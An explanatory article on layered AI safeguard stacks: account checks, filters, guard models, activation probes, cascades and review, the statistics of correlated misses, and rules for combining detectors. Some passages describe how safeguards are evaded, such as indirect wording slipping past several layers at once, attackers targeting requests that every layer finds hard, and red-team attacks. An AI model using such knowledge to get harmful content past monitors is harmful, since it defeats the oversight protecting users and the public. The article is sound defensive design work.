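# Designing for diversity in AI safeguard stacks

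## Safeguard stacks and the meaning of diversity

A safeguard stack is the set of safeguards that a developer places in and around one AI system, together with the rule that combines their verdicts. Each safeguard is a layer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build stacks because no single safeguard is reliable. People find ways to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, and filters let some harmful text through. Monitors that check requests and responses are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models.

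Developers stack safeguards so that if one layer misses a harmful request, another may catch it. This only works to the extent that the layers miss different requests. Two layers that miss the same ones protect hardly better than one. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues for imperfect guardrails "with uncorrelated failure modes". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable model, follows the same reasoning. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Diversity here means the differences that designers build into layers in the hope of making their failures differ.

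### Two requests, seven layers

Suppose two people write to the same chatbot. One wants to poison people and asks for instructions for producing a toxin in quantity. The other, a nurse, asks how hospitals treat someone poisoned by that toxin. The safeguard stack in this example is a composite, and real stacks leave out some of its layers or run them in a different order.

An account check comes before any text. It uses what the developer knows about the person, such as a verified identity, an employer, a country, and the account's past behaviour. Fixed rules then determine what the account may do, often by assigning a level of access instead of a yes or no. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. Neither of the two users has a record, so both get standard access.

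The next safeguard is a written filter, a list of words or character patterns that triggers on any match. It checks only the characters in the text. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its report on frontier mitigations that such tools are fast and consistent but miss whatever depends on context. If the list contains the toxin's name, both the nurse's question and the poisoner's will trigger the filter.

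An input classifier reads the whole prompt and estimates the probability that it violates a policy. It is usually a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text against a safety policy. A developer can instruct an existing language model to do this, which is quick to set up, or train one on labelled examples, which takes longer but tends to cost less per message. If the classifier works well, the poisoner's request scores high and the nurse's scores low, though the nurse's will probably score higher than a question about gardening.

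The request then reaches the protected model, whose trained refusal is another layer. During training, developers show the model examples of declined requests and reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model learns a tendency to refuse some requests. It responds to the conversation with an answer, a partial answer or a refusal, but gives no separate score, so a developer who wants stricter behaviour generally has to train it in. OpenAI trained Astra to have a second, more cautious boundary that the company can enable for risky settings.

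While the model generates its answer, an activation probe can read its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally along the way. In the simplest form, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe for the models of the developer Anthropic, the probe computes

p = σ(w·a + b)

at each token (a word or piece of a word). Here a is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes the sum into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model has computed the activations anyway, so the probe costs next to nothing, whereas monitors that read text add delay and computing cost. The drawback is that the weights fit one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one.

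Some output classifiers read only the response. Others, called exchange classifiers, judge it together with the prompt, which matters because some responses look innocent out of context. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier checks the response in batches of tokens during generation, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Later review examines accounts rather than individual messages. Automated systems, and in some cases people, look for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to get the same kind of help, and the developer may then restrict or ban the user. Review cannot undo an answer already given, but it can prevent further ones. OpenAI relies on this for biology because its working hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one response that gets past one layer matters less.

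A flag from one of these layers doesn't always lead to a refusal. In Astra's stack, a fast classifier only determines whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. It passes such messages to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. The classifier would flag the nurse's question, but the reasoner would allow the response if the stack works as intended. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested with red-teamers, the first stage used little compute and sent about a tenth of traffic to a more compute-intensive second stage.

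When the model acts as an agent, running code or handling files for a user, a monitor can also read its written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI runs such a monitor while the agent works, and concedes that the agent can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. Other safeguards act before any request arrives. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists training-data filtering and pre-release evaluation among current practices, alongside monitoring and access control.

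### Misses, false refusals and thresholds

A miss occurs when a layer lets through the poisoner's request or the answer to it. A false refusal occurs when the stack blocks or refuses the nurse, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic blocked or refused in this way. For a single layer, researchers usually count wrong flags, whether or not a refusal follows. Classifiers and probes produce scores, so the developer has to choose a threshold score above which the layer flags a case. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and raises false refusals. The resulting pair of error rates is the layer's operating point.

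Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate first and then count misses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set every monitor to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter rate of 0.1 percent on the same collection. At a 1 percent rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag ten thousand of them.

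These rates also depend heavily on which harmless text is counted. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, calibrated their detectors to block 1 percent of 805 general instructions and found that the rate was different on other harmless collections. A rate measured on all traffic will look far better than one measured on the questions nearest the boundary. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05 percent of Anthropic's live traffic; its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percent on a sample of 5,000 conversations. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's safeguards on biology only. OpenAI reports that, by SecureBio's count, the safeguarded system missed 17.1 percent of the requests it should have refused and refused 4.7 percent of the harmless ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had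 33.8 percent misses and only 1 percent false refusals. Astra's safeguards may well discriminate better, but some of the drop in misses could come from a stricter operating point, and these two pairs of rates are not enough to tell how much.

AUROC is a common statistic that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A layer can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful cases at the threshold it uses. On one set of harmful requests in Karne's tests, the guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54 percent of the requests at its 1 percent threshold.

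### Seven ways for layers to differ

Two layers can differ in mechanism, base model, training data, developer, written policy, position in the pipeline, and the information they receive. Real pairs tend to differ in several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which difference produced a given result.

Safeguards differ most visibly in mechanism. A word list, a guard model and a probe compute their verdicts in quite different ways. Differences in base model and training data are easier to overlook. Two guard models may start from different language models but learn from much the same examples, or share a base model and learn from different examples. Differences in mechanism can also hide shared training data. For example, Karne trained the activation probes on prompts from the dataset published with WildGuard, one of the guard models in the same comparison.

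Using models from different developers is a rough proxy for diversity, and perhaps a poor one. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute, argues that models from different companies share blind spots because they share kinds of data, architecture and training. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a benchmark question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This evidence is second-hand and concerns benchmark questions, so it is a reason to suspect that safeguards share blind spots too, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

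Written policy is different because it defines what a layer should block. Layers that enforce the same policy with different models or mechanisms have implementation diversity. Layers that enforce different definitions of what to block have specification diversity, and when they disagree, they may both be working as intended. Astra's stack has some of both. Its monitors block certain laboratory help that could serve both research and weapons work, including help that OpenAI did not train the model itself to refuse.

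A layer's position determines whether it acts before, during or after generation. It can also change the input to later layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that when one layer alters the prompt, the next receives the altered version, so testing the two side by side does not reproduce how they behave in sequence.

Changing only the information a layer receives can affect how well it works. Cunningham and colleagues gave the kind of classifier they had trained to judge prompts the response as well, with no special retraining. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers. The counts are small, 2 against 13, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the older layers failed because they lacked context.

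Differences that seem large can also provide very little benefit. Karne took 647 harmful requests and prepared three versions of each, with the same aim stated indirectly, directly or bluntly. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful in 297 of those cases, so the softer versions were not merely milder questions.

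Two further layers are Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that reads the prompt's text, and one of Karne's probes, which reads Gemma's internal activations. They differ in mechanism, base model, training and information, and both differ from Gemma's own refusal training. Of the 344 requests, Llama Guard 3 missed 321 and the probe missed 259, so at least 236 got past both, and Gemma answered every one of them. Karne attributes this shared failure to the fact that all three safeguards respond to how explicitly the wording states the harm. The size of the overlap depends on the pair, since Llama Guard 3 was the weakest of the four guards in the main comparison and the strongest missed 153. Indirect wording was enough to get requests past the stack, even though nobody was trying to defeat it.

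### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude from older research on combined classifiers that diversity has to be measured and can't be inferred from two components looking different. A designer therefore needs to know how much each of the seven differences makes the components' failures differ, and how much it adds to false refusals, delay and upkeep. The available evidence is of several kinds that are not interchangeable.

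- Theory works out how much a given overlap between misses costs a stack, but it cannot supply the overlap.
- Experiments without an attacker, such as Karne's, put a fixed set of requests to every layer and count the common misses, which measures overlap on wording that nobody has tuned against the safeguards.
- Experiments with an adaptive attacker, one who knows or learns about the safeguards and adjusts to them, show what protection remains under pressure, for the attack method used. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, attacks succeeded against the same guard model 3 percent of the time with one method and 19 percent with another.
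- Benchmark comparisons can cover hundreds of models and show whether different developers' models err together, on questions that may not resemble real misuse.
- Policy audits compare written rules, and can show whether two layers disagree about what counts as harmful or only about how to detect it.
- Red-teaming shows that a weakness exists and roughly how much work it took to find, and it never proves that none remains. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found one method that drew fully detailed answers to every test question from the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme later found attacks that worked across questions, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.
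- Live traffic gives the most realistic picture of how often a stack interrupts users; it says little about misses, because nobody labels the harmful cases that slip by.
- Developers' disclosures show which layers a company runs and what it intends by them, within the limits of what it chooses to publish. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarises a longer internal report, and the company withholds details that might help attackers.

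## The probability that two safeguards fail together

Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, and a request gets through only when both miss it. The share that gets through could be anywhere from zero, if the layers never miss the same request, to 10 percent, if they always miss the same ones and the second layer is useless. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 percent, but that is correct only if a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability that the other will miss too.

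### The joint miss rate

Let M1 be 1 if the first layer misses a given request and 0 if it catches it, and define M2 the same way for the second layer. Over all harmful requests, M1 averages p1, the first layer's miss rate, and M2 averages p2. The product M1·M2 is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p1·p2 from that average gives the covariance of the two results, a measure of how far they vary together. The failure correlation φ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

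joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The first term is the probability that both layers would fail if their failures were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. The formula holds exactly for any two layers that judge the same requests in parallel, however they work.

If two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and their misses are uncorrelated (φ = 0), the joint miss rate is 1 percent. If φ is 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.43 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0487, or about 4.9 percent. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 49 then get past both layers instead of 10. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median φ of 0.43 among pairs of language models judging an AI agent's proposed actions, so this value is realistic for some safeguards.

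As the layers improve, the true joint miss rate becomes a larger multiple of the rate calculated by assuming independence. If both layers miss only 1 percent and φ stays at 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.44 percent, about 44 times the rate under independence. Reducing each layer's miss rate tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent, therefore reduces the joint rate only about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the layers failed independently.

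A correlated second layer can still be well worth adding. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that it lowers the miss rate by p1 × (1 − conditional bypass rate), which is positive whenever the second layer catches anything the first misses. In the example, the conditional bypass rate is 0.0487 / 0.10, or 49 percent. The second layer therefore catches about half of the harmful requests that the first layer misses, even though it catches 90 percent of harmful requests overall. That may be enough to justify the layer, but it is well below the 90 percent a designer might expect.

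It is hard to compare φ between pairs, because its maximum depends on the miss rates. Two layers can't jointly miss more requests than the better one misses alone. If p1 is the smaller miss rate, the joint miss rate is therefore at most p1, and substituting this into the formula gives

φ_max = √(p1(1−p2) / (p2(1−p1)))

The maximum φ equals 1 only when the two miss rates are the same. If one layer misses 5 percent and the other 50 percent, the maximum is 0.23. At that value the weaker layer catches nothing the stronger one misses, even though 0.23 might look like a weak correlation. Yang therefore reports both the raw φ and φ as a fraction of its maximum. φ also has a minimum. For two layers that each miss 10 percent, it is −0.11, which occurs when they never miss the same request.

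### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers, which is easier to interpret. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p1·p2). If n independent layers each missed a share g of harmful requests, together they would miss g to the power n. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is the n that reproduces the observed joint miss rate:

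n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

In the first example this is ln(0.0487) / ln(0.10), or about 1.3, so the two layers give as much protection as 1.3 independent ones.

The value is lowest under complete coupling, when every other layer shares all of the best layer's misses. This floor is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g), which equals 1 when the miss rates are equal and is higher otherwise. For the layers that miss 5 and 50 percent, g is 0.158 and the floor is 1.6, so the pair scores 1.6 even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang reports the floor beside every value, and sometimes rescales the value so that 0 means complete coupling and 1 means independence. On that scale the first example scores 0.31.

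This number measures independence, so a stack with a higher value isn't necessarily safer. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful requests score 2 and let 25 percent through, while the pair that scores 1.3 lets through 4.9 percent. Yang chose the geometric mean so that a layer's accuracy alone wouldn't raise the number. If testers find no joint misses, they can give only a lower bound on n, which depends on how many cases they tried.

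### How case difficulty makes failures coincide

φ describes an overlap without explaining it. One explanation comes from software engineering. To make critical software such as flight control more reliable, engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions to the same specification, hoping that the versions won't share bugs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed that separate development doesn't make failures independent, even if the teams have no influence on each other at all.

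Eckhardt and Lee's model randomly draws an input x from the inputs that the software will receive in use, and a program from all the programs that competent teams might have written. They define θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that fail on x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. For safeguards, x is a harmful request, and θ(x) is the chance that a random choice from all the safeguards that developers might have built will miss it.

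Take two programs drawn independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², so on that input their failures really are independent. But in use nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. Writing E for an average and Var for a variance,

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two programs' average failure rates, which would be the probability that both fail if their failures were independent. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

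They illustrate the result with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but they land tails together with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. Neither coin affects the other, so the excess comes entirely from the condition they share.

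The excess could be much larger for safeguards. Suppose that 10 percent of harmful requests are hard, perhaps because of indirect wording, and that each layer misses these with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.022. Each layer then misses 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022, or about 10 percent of harmful requests, as before. Even if two layers share no code, training data or developer, both miss 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022², or about 6.4 percent. That corresponds to a φ of 0.61 and only 1.2 multiplication-equivalent layers.

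Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that a failure is evidence that the input was difficult. In the example, 10 percent of all requests are hard, compared with 80 percent of the requests the first layer misses. The second layer therefore faces a much harder set of requests than the first. Littlewood also describes the two extremes. If all inputs are equally difficult, the joint failure rate is p². If each input defeats either every layer or none, the joint failure rate is p, and adding layers does not reduce it.

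This makes a measured φ harder to interpret. Variation in the difficulty of requests alone can produce a high value, so a high value doesn't show that two safeguards share a flaw in their design or training. Yang cautions that even the correlation left after adjusting for difficulty isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, since the adjustment depends on how one measures difficulty. A developer could benefit from replacing one of two similar classifiers if their similarity is the problem, but replacing it will help much less if the same requests are hard for every available replacement.

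Adding more layers from the same population doesn't help much either. In the example, a third layer lowers the joint miss rate from 6.4 to 5.1 percent, and a fourth lowers it to 4.1 percent. Four independent layers would miss only 0.01 percent. Nearly everything that gets past the first two layers is hard, and each additional layer catches only a fifth of it.

Improving the layers can also help less than their individual miss rates suggest. Suppose developers train both layers until they catch every easy request but still miss as many hard ones as before. Each layer's miss rate falls from 10 to 8 percent, but the joint miss rate remains about 6.4 percent, and φ rises to 0.78. Littlewood raised a similar worry about the beta factor, which reliability engineers use for the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. Engineers often treat this factor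 as fixed, but it will rise as the components improve if that work does little to reduce the failures they share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs under repair and examines how debugging can make each version more reliable while reducing the diversity between versions.

Experimental evidence supports the model's main prediction, at least for software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Diversity still helped. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions, though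 some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

That spread points to a limit of the theory. Eckhardt and Lee's result gives an average over all the pairs that might have been built, but a developer deploys one particular pair, and those two programs could happen to fail on entirely different inputs. The joint-failure formula with a measured φ is the right tool for layers that already exist. The difficulty model is more useful earlier, when a developer is deciding how to build or choose the layers.

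### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so whatever is difficult for one is equally difficult for the other on average. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They let the programs come from two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On a given input x, the two programs both fail with probability θA(x)·θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

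E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance replaces the variance, so this term can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose again that each layer finds 10 percent of harmful requests hard, missing those with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.022. This time, though, the two layers find entirely different requests hard. If a request is hard for one layer, both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.022, or 0.0176. For the 80 percent of requests that neither layer finds hard, the probability is 0.022², or about 0.0005. The weighted total is 0.39 percent, down from 6.4 percent when both layers found the same requests hard, although each layer's own miss rate is unchanged.

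The table shows some intermediate cases. Each layer misses about 10 percent of requests in every case, and only the overlap between the two hard groups changes.

| Share of requests hard for both layers | Joint miss rate | φ | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the hard groups are identical) | 6.4% | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 3.4% | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0% (the hard groups are disjoint) | 0.4% | −0.07 | 2.4 |

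The two safeguards fail independently when 1 percent of requests are hard for both, which is the overlap that two unrelated groups of 10 percent would have by chance. Most of the possible gain comes from reducing the overlap to that level. Halving the overlap already removes nearly half of the joint misses, so layers don't need opposite weaknesses to be useful together.

Designers can force layers to differ instead of building them separately and hoping they do. Airbus forced its teams to differ in this way when developing flight-control software for the A320. The theoretical case for this comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the average joint failure rate of a pair built with methods A and B can't exceed the geometric mean of the rates for an AA pair and a BB pair. If the AA and BB pairs would be equally good, the mixed pair is therefore at least as good, and it is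 better unless exactly the same things are difficult for both methods. For larger systems that fail only if every version fails, Littlewood and Miller found that five versions built with three comparable methods are better split two, two and one than three, one and one. They found no such simple rule for systems that need two of three versions to succeed, and Littlewood and colleagues note that forced diversity can even make those systems worse.

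The condition that the methods be comparable matters in practice. The two similar layers jointly miss 6.4 percent of harmful requests. If a developer replaces one with a layer that misses 70 percent, but whose misses are unrelated to the other layer's, the joint miss rate rises to 7 percent even though the new pair is far more diverse. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that two methods that are each worse than A may together beat any pair containing A, if they differ enough from one another. A developer therefore can't settle such cases by ranking layers on individual performance alone or on diversity alone.

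The model also gives no reason to expect negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from one experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. The covariance was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood and colleagues think positive covariance is likely in real projects, and they see no way to justify assuming otherwise for a real system. In Karne's tests, some requests got past a guard model, a probe and the protected model's own refusal, which suggests that positive covariance is likely for safeguards too. If indirect wording makes a request hard for all three, using different mechanisms leaves much of the covariance in place. It seems reasonable to force differences between layers, but not to claim that the layers fail independently because of those differences.

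### When an attacker chooses the cases

These models come from engineering, where nobody deliberately chooses the inputs that cause failures. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies them to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the next attack is still uncertain to the defender, although some security specialists object that probability doesn't apply because an attacker knows what he is doing. They admit that the probabilities may be very hard to estimate. There is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds but almost none on a single attack by a hostile government.

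Littlewood and Miller's equation applies directly to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of an attack. Here θA(x) is the probability that detector A misses attack x. Buying the two detectors with the best individual scores may be a mistake, because the joint miss rate also depends on the covariance between their miss probabilities. Nobody can know θ for every possible attack, but testers can estimate average miss rates for types of attack. If at least one of the detectors is equally likely to miss every attack within a type, the covariance within that type is zero. If this holds for every type, the joint miss rate is the sum, over types, of each type's share of attacks times the two detectors' miss rates for that type.

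However strongly the two layers' misses coincide within each type of attack, the joint miss rate can't exceed the sum, over all types, of the type's share times the lower of the two layers' miss rates on that type. In the safeguard example with disjoint hard groups, this bound is 2.2 percent, because every request is easy for at least one layer. If the hard groups are identical, the bound is 10 percent, so these measurements alone would not establish that the second layer adds anything. Results broken down by type of attack are therefore much more useful to a designer than an average over a mixed test set.

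Littlewood and Strigini use such breakdowns for what they call tailored diversity, choosing each layer to be strong where the others are known to be weak. Designers who only keep the layers separate can at best aim for independence. Tailoring is more demanding because someone must know in advance where each layer is weak.

The weak point in these calculations is the share of requests that are hard, because attackers control it. The examples above set it at 10 percent, but an attacker who learns which requests are hard can send only those. If both layers find the same requests hard, the joint miss rate on that traffic is 0.8², or 64 percent, ten times the average. If the hard groups are disjoint, the attacker does best by sending requests from either layer's hard group, and the joint miss rate is only 1.8 percent. Diversity therefore helps more against this attacker than the averages suggest.

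The 1.8 percent probability applies to a single request, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 83 percent. A real attacker may do better by learning from each failure, or worse if the stack detects the pattern and suspends the account. The formulas above don't account for learning or suspension. Yang states explicitly that a value near 2 for multiplication-equivalent layers, measured on a fixed set of cases, offers no assurance against an attack aimed at whatever the layers all miss.

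An adaptive attacker also undermines the assumption that both layers judge the same request, because an attacker will word a request differently to get past a filter than to get past a guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that each layer, attacked separately, may let through the same harmful aims, yet one layer may catch the prompt that defeats the other. Correlating the results of the separate attacks would then overstate the stack's joint miss rate, and in other cases it could understate it. Measuring what an attacker can get past the stack requires attacking the assembled stack.

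## Rules for combining the verdicts of several detectors

A fusion rule turns the detectors' verdicts or scores into one decision, and the same two detectors can perform very differently under different rules. The joint miss rate measures a stack's protection only if the rule is to block every request that at least one layer flags.

### Any, all and k of n

Suppose two detectors each catch 90 percent of harmful cases and flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Under an "any" rule, the stack blocks a case if either detector flags it. It misses a harmful case only when both detectors miss it (0.1 × 0.1), so it catches 99 percent of harmful cases. It allows a harmless case only when neither detector flags it (0.99 × 0.99), so it blocks 1.99 percent of harmless cases. Under an "all" rule, the stack blocks a case only if both detectors flag it, so it catches 81 percent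 of harmful cases (0.9 × 0.9) and blocks 0.01 percent of harmless ones (0.01 × 0.01).

Real detectors' errors overlap, both in the harmful cases they miss and in the harmless cases they flag. The table compares independent errors with a correlation of 0.43 among misses and among false flags, the value used earlier for misses.

| Rule | Catches, independent errors | Flags, independent errors | Catches, correlated errors | Flags, correlated errors |
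|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Any | 99% | 1.99% | 95.1% | 1.56% |
| All | 81% | 0.01% | 84.9% | 0.44% |

When detectors make correlated errors, both the "any" rule and the "all" rule perform more like a single detector. Under the "any" rule, shared misses let harmful requests through, but shared false flags help because the detectors wrongly flag the same harmless request rather than two different ones. Under the "all" rule, shared false flags hurt and shared misses help. A designer therefore needs to know the fusion rule before choosing diverse detectors. The detectors should miss different harmful requests under "any" and wrongly flag different harmless requests under "all".

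With three or more detectors, a stack can also block when at least k of the n detectors flag a case. Three independent detectors of the same quality, with two flags required, catch 97.2 percent of harmful requests and flag 0.03 percent of harmless ones, making fewer errors of both kinds than a single detector. Much of this improvement depends on independence. In the earlier example where the same tenth of harmful requests is hard for every detector, two-of-three catches only 90.9 percent, because most of the votes on those hard requests are usually wrong. But Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues found that some kinds of dependence between classifiers greatly improve a majority vote, and that negative dependence is generally preferable.

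Counting rules also need a plan for detectors that return no verdict. The required count has to change with the number of reports available, as Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of how sensor networks combine reports. If one of the three detectors times out and the stack still requires two flags, both remaining detectors must flag, as under an "all" rule, and the catch rate drops from 97.2 to 81 percent.

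### Comparing rules at the same false-positive rate

The jump from 90 to 99 percent under the "any" rule overstates the benefit of the second detector. The pair flags almost twice as much harmless traffic as the single detector, which would also catch more if its threshold were lowered until it flagged the same amount. A fair comparison holds the pair to the same total false-positive rate as the single detector.

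Comparing one detector with a pair requires knowing how the single detector's misses change as its threshold moves. If each detector's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for harmless and harmful cases, a detector that catches 90 percent of harmful cases at a 1 percent false-positive rate has its two curves 3.6 standard deviations apart. With its threshold set to flag 1.99 percent of harmless traffic, that detector alone catches 94 percent. Adding the second detector therefore raises the catch rate from 94 to 99 percent at the same false-positive rate.

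The designer can also keep the budget at 1 percent and tighten both thresholds so that each detector flags about 0.5 percent. Each then catches only 85 percent of harmful cases, but the pair catches 97.7 percent if the scores are independent, which is still a large gain. If the scores have a correlation of 0.72, which produces the earlier φ of 0.43 between misses, the pair catches 92.6 percent.

The gain can disappear when the second detector is weaker. For example, the second detector might catch only half of harmful cases at a 1 percent false-positive rate. If the two detectors split the total allowed false-positive rate evenly and all their errors are independent, the pair misses 9 percent of harmful cases, compared with 10 percent for the strong detector alone. A correlation of just 0.06 between their misses removes that advantage.

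Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives a similar warning about identity checks. In its example, a weak test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, while a stronger test has rates of 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Requiring people to pass both tests, which corresponds to blocking on any flag, leaves 1 false acceptance but causes 1,099 false rejections, 5.5 times as many errors in total. Daugman counts both kinds of error equally, so this isn't an argument against the rule where one miss is far worse than a thousand false refusals. But it does show that the weaker test's threshold has to change before the tests are combined.

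An even split of the budget is often a poor choice. The designer could instead give nearly all of it to the strong detector and let the weak one flag only its most extreme cases. If thresholds can be chosen freely, the best pair does at least as well as its better member on the traffic used for tuning, because the designer can switch the weaker detector off. Karne found no pair among seven monitors that beat the best single monitor under an "any" rule at a total of 1 percent, but set both monitors in each pair to the same percentile of harmless traffic. An uneven split might have done somewhat better.

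### Adding scores instead of counting votes

A yes-or-no vote treats a score just below the threshold like a score of zero, so averaging the scores can catch requests that no detector flags alone. In the bell-curve example, if two independent detectors each score a request higher than 95 percent of harmless traffic, neither flags it at its 1 percent threshold. But harmless requests rarely score that high on both, so the average of the two scores is just high enough to rank among the top 1 percent of harmless averages.

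Combining votes also leaves few thresholds to choose from. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) points out that n binary votes can produce at most 2ⁿ different strengths of evidence. Two equally good detectors produce only three, depending on whether neither, one or both flag the input. If their thresholds are fixed so that each independently flags 1 percent of harmless traffic, the combined system can flag either 0.01 percent of that traffic, by requiring both votes, or 1.99 percent, by requiring only one.

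The table compares the rules in the bell-curve example, with the total false-positive rate fixed at 1 percent.

| Rule | Harmful cases missed, independent scores | Harmful cases missed, correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 10% |
| Any, both thresholds tightened | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| All, both thresholds loosened | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Averaged scores | 0.3% | 5.9% |

The "any" and "all" rules perform almost equally well when given the same budget. Averaging does best, although correlation between detectors removes most of its advantage. In studies of identity checks, combining scores has consistently worked well when nobody is attacking. In a report by NIST, the US standards agency, combining the scores of two fingerprints, or of a fingerprint and a face, usually cut false rejections by 50 to 90 percent compared with using the stronger of the two alone.

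Adding detectors' scores is justified by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an output on a harmful case divided by its probability on a harmless one. For a fixed false-positive rate, a stack catches the most harmful cases by blocking those whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. If the detectors are conditionally independent given whether the case is harmful, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Suppose each detector flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. A flag then has a ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90, and a pass has a ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. Using natural logarithms, each flag adds 4.5 to the total and each pass subtracts 2.3, and the stack blocks the case if the total exceeds its threshold.

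Two detectors are conditionally independent if, among harmful cases alone and among harmless cases alone, one detector's output doesn't change the probabilities for the other's. Abdelkader and colleagues explain that this weighted sum is the optimal way to combine fixed votes when the detectors are conditionally independent and their error rates are known. Better detectors get larger weights. If all detectors are equally good, the sum reduces to counting flags, so "any" and "all" are the same rule with different thresholds. The sum is optimal only among rules that use just the votes, and a rule that also uses the original scores can do better.

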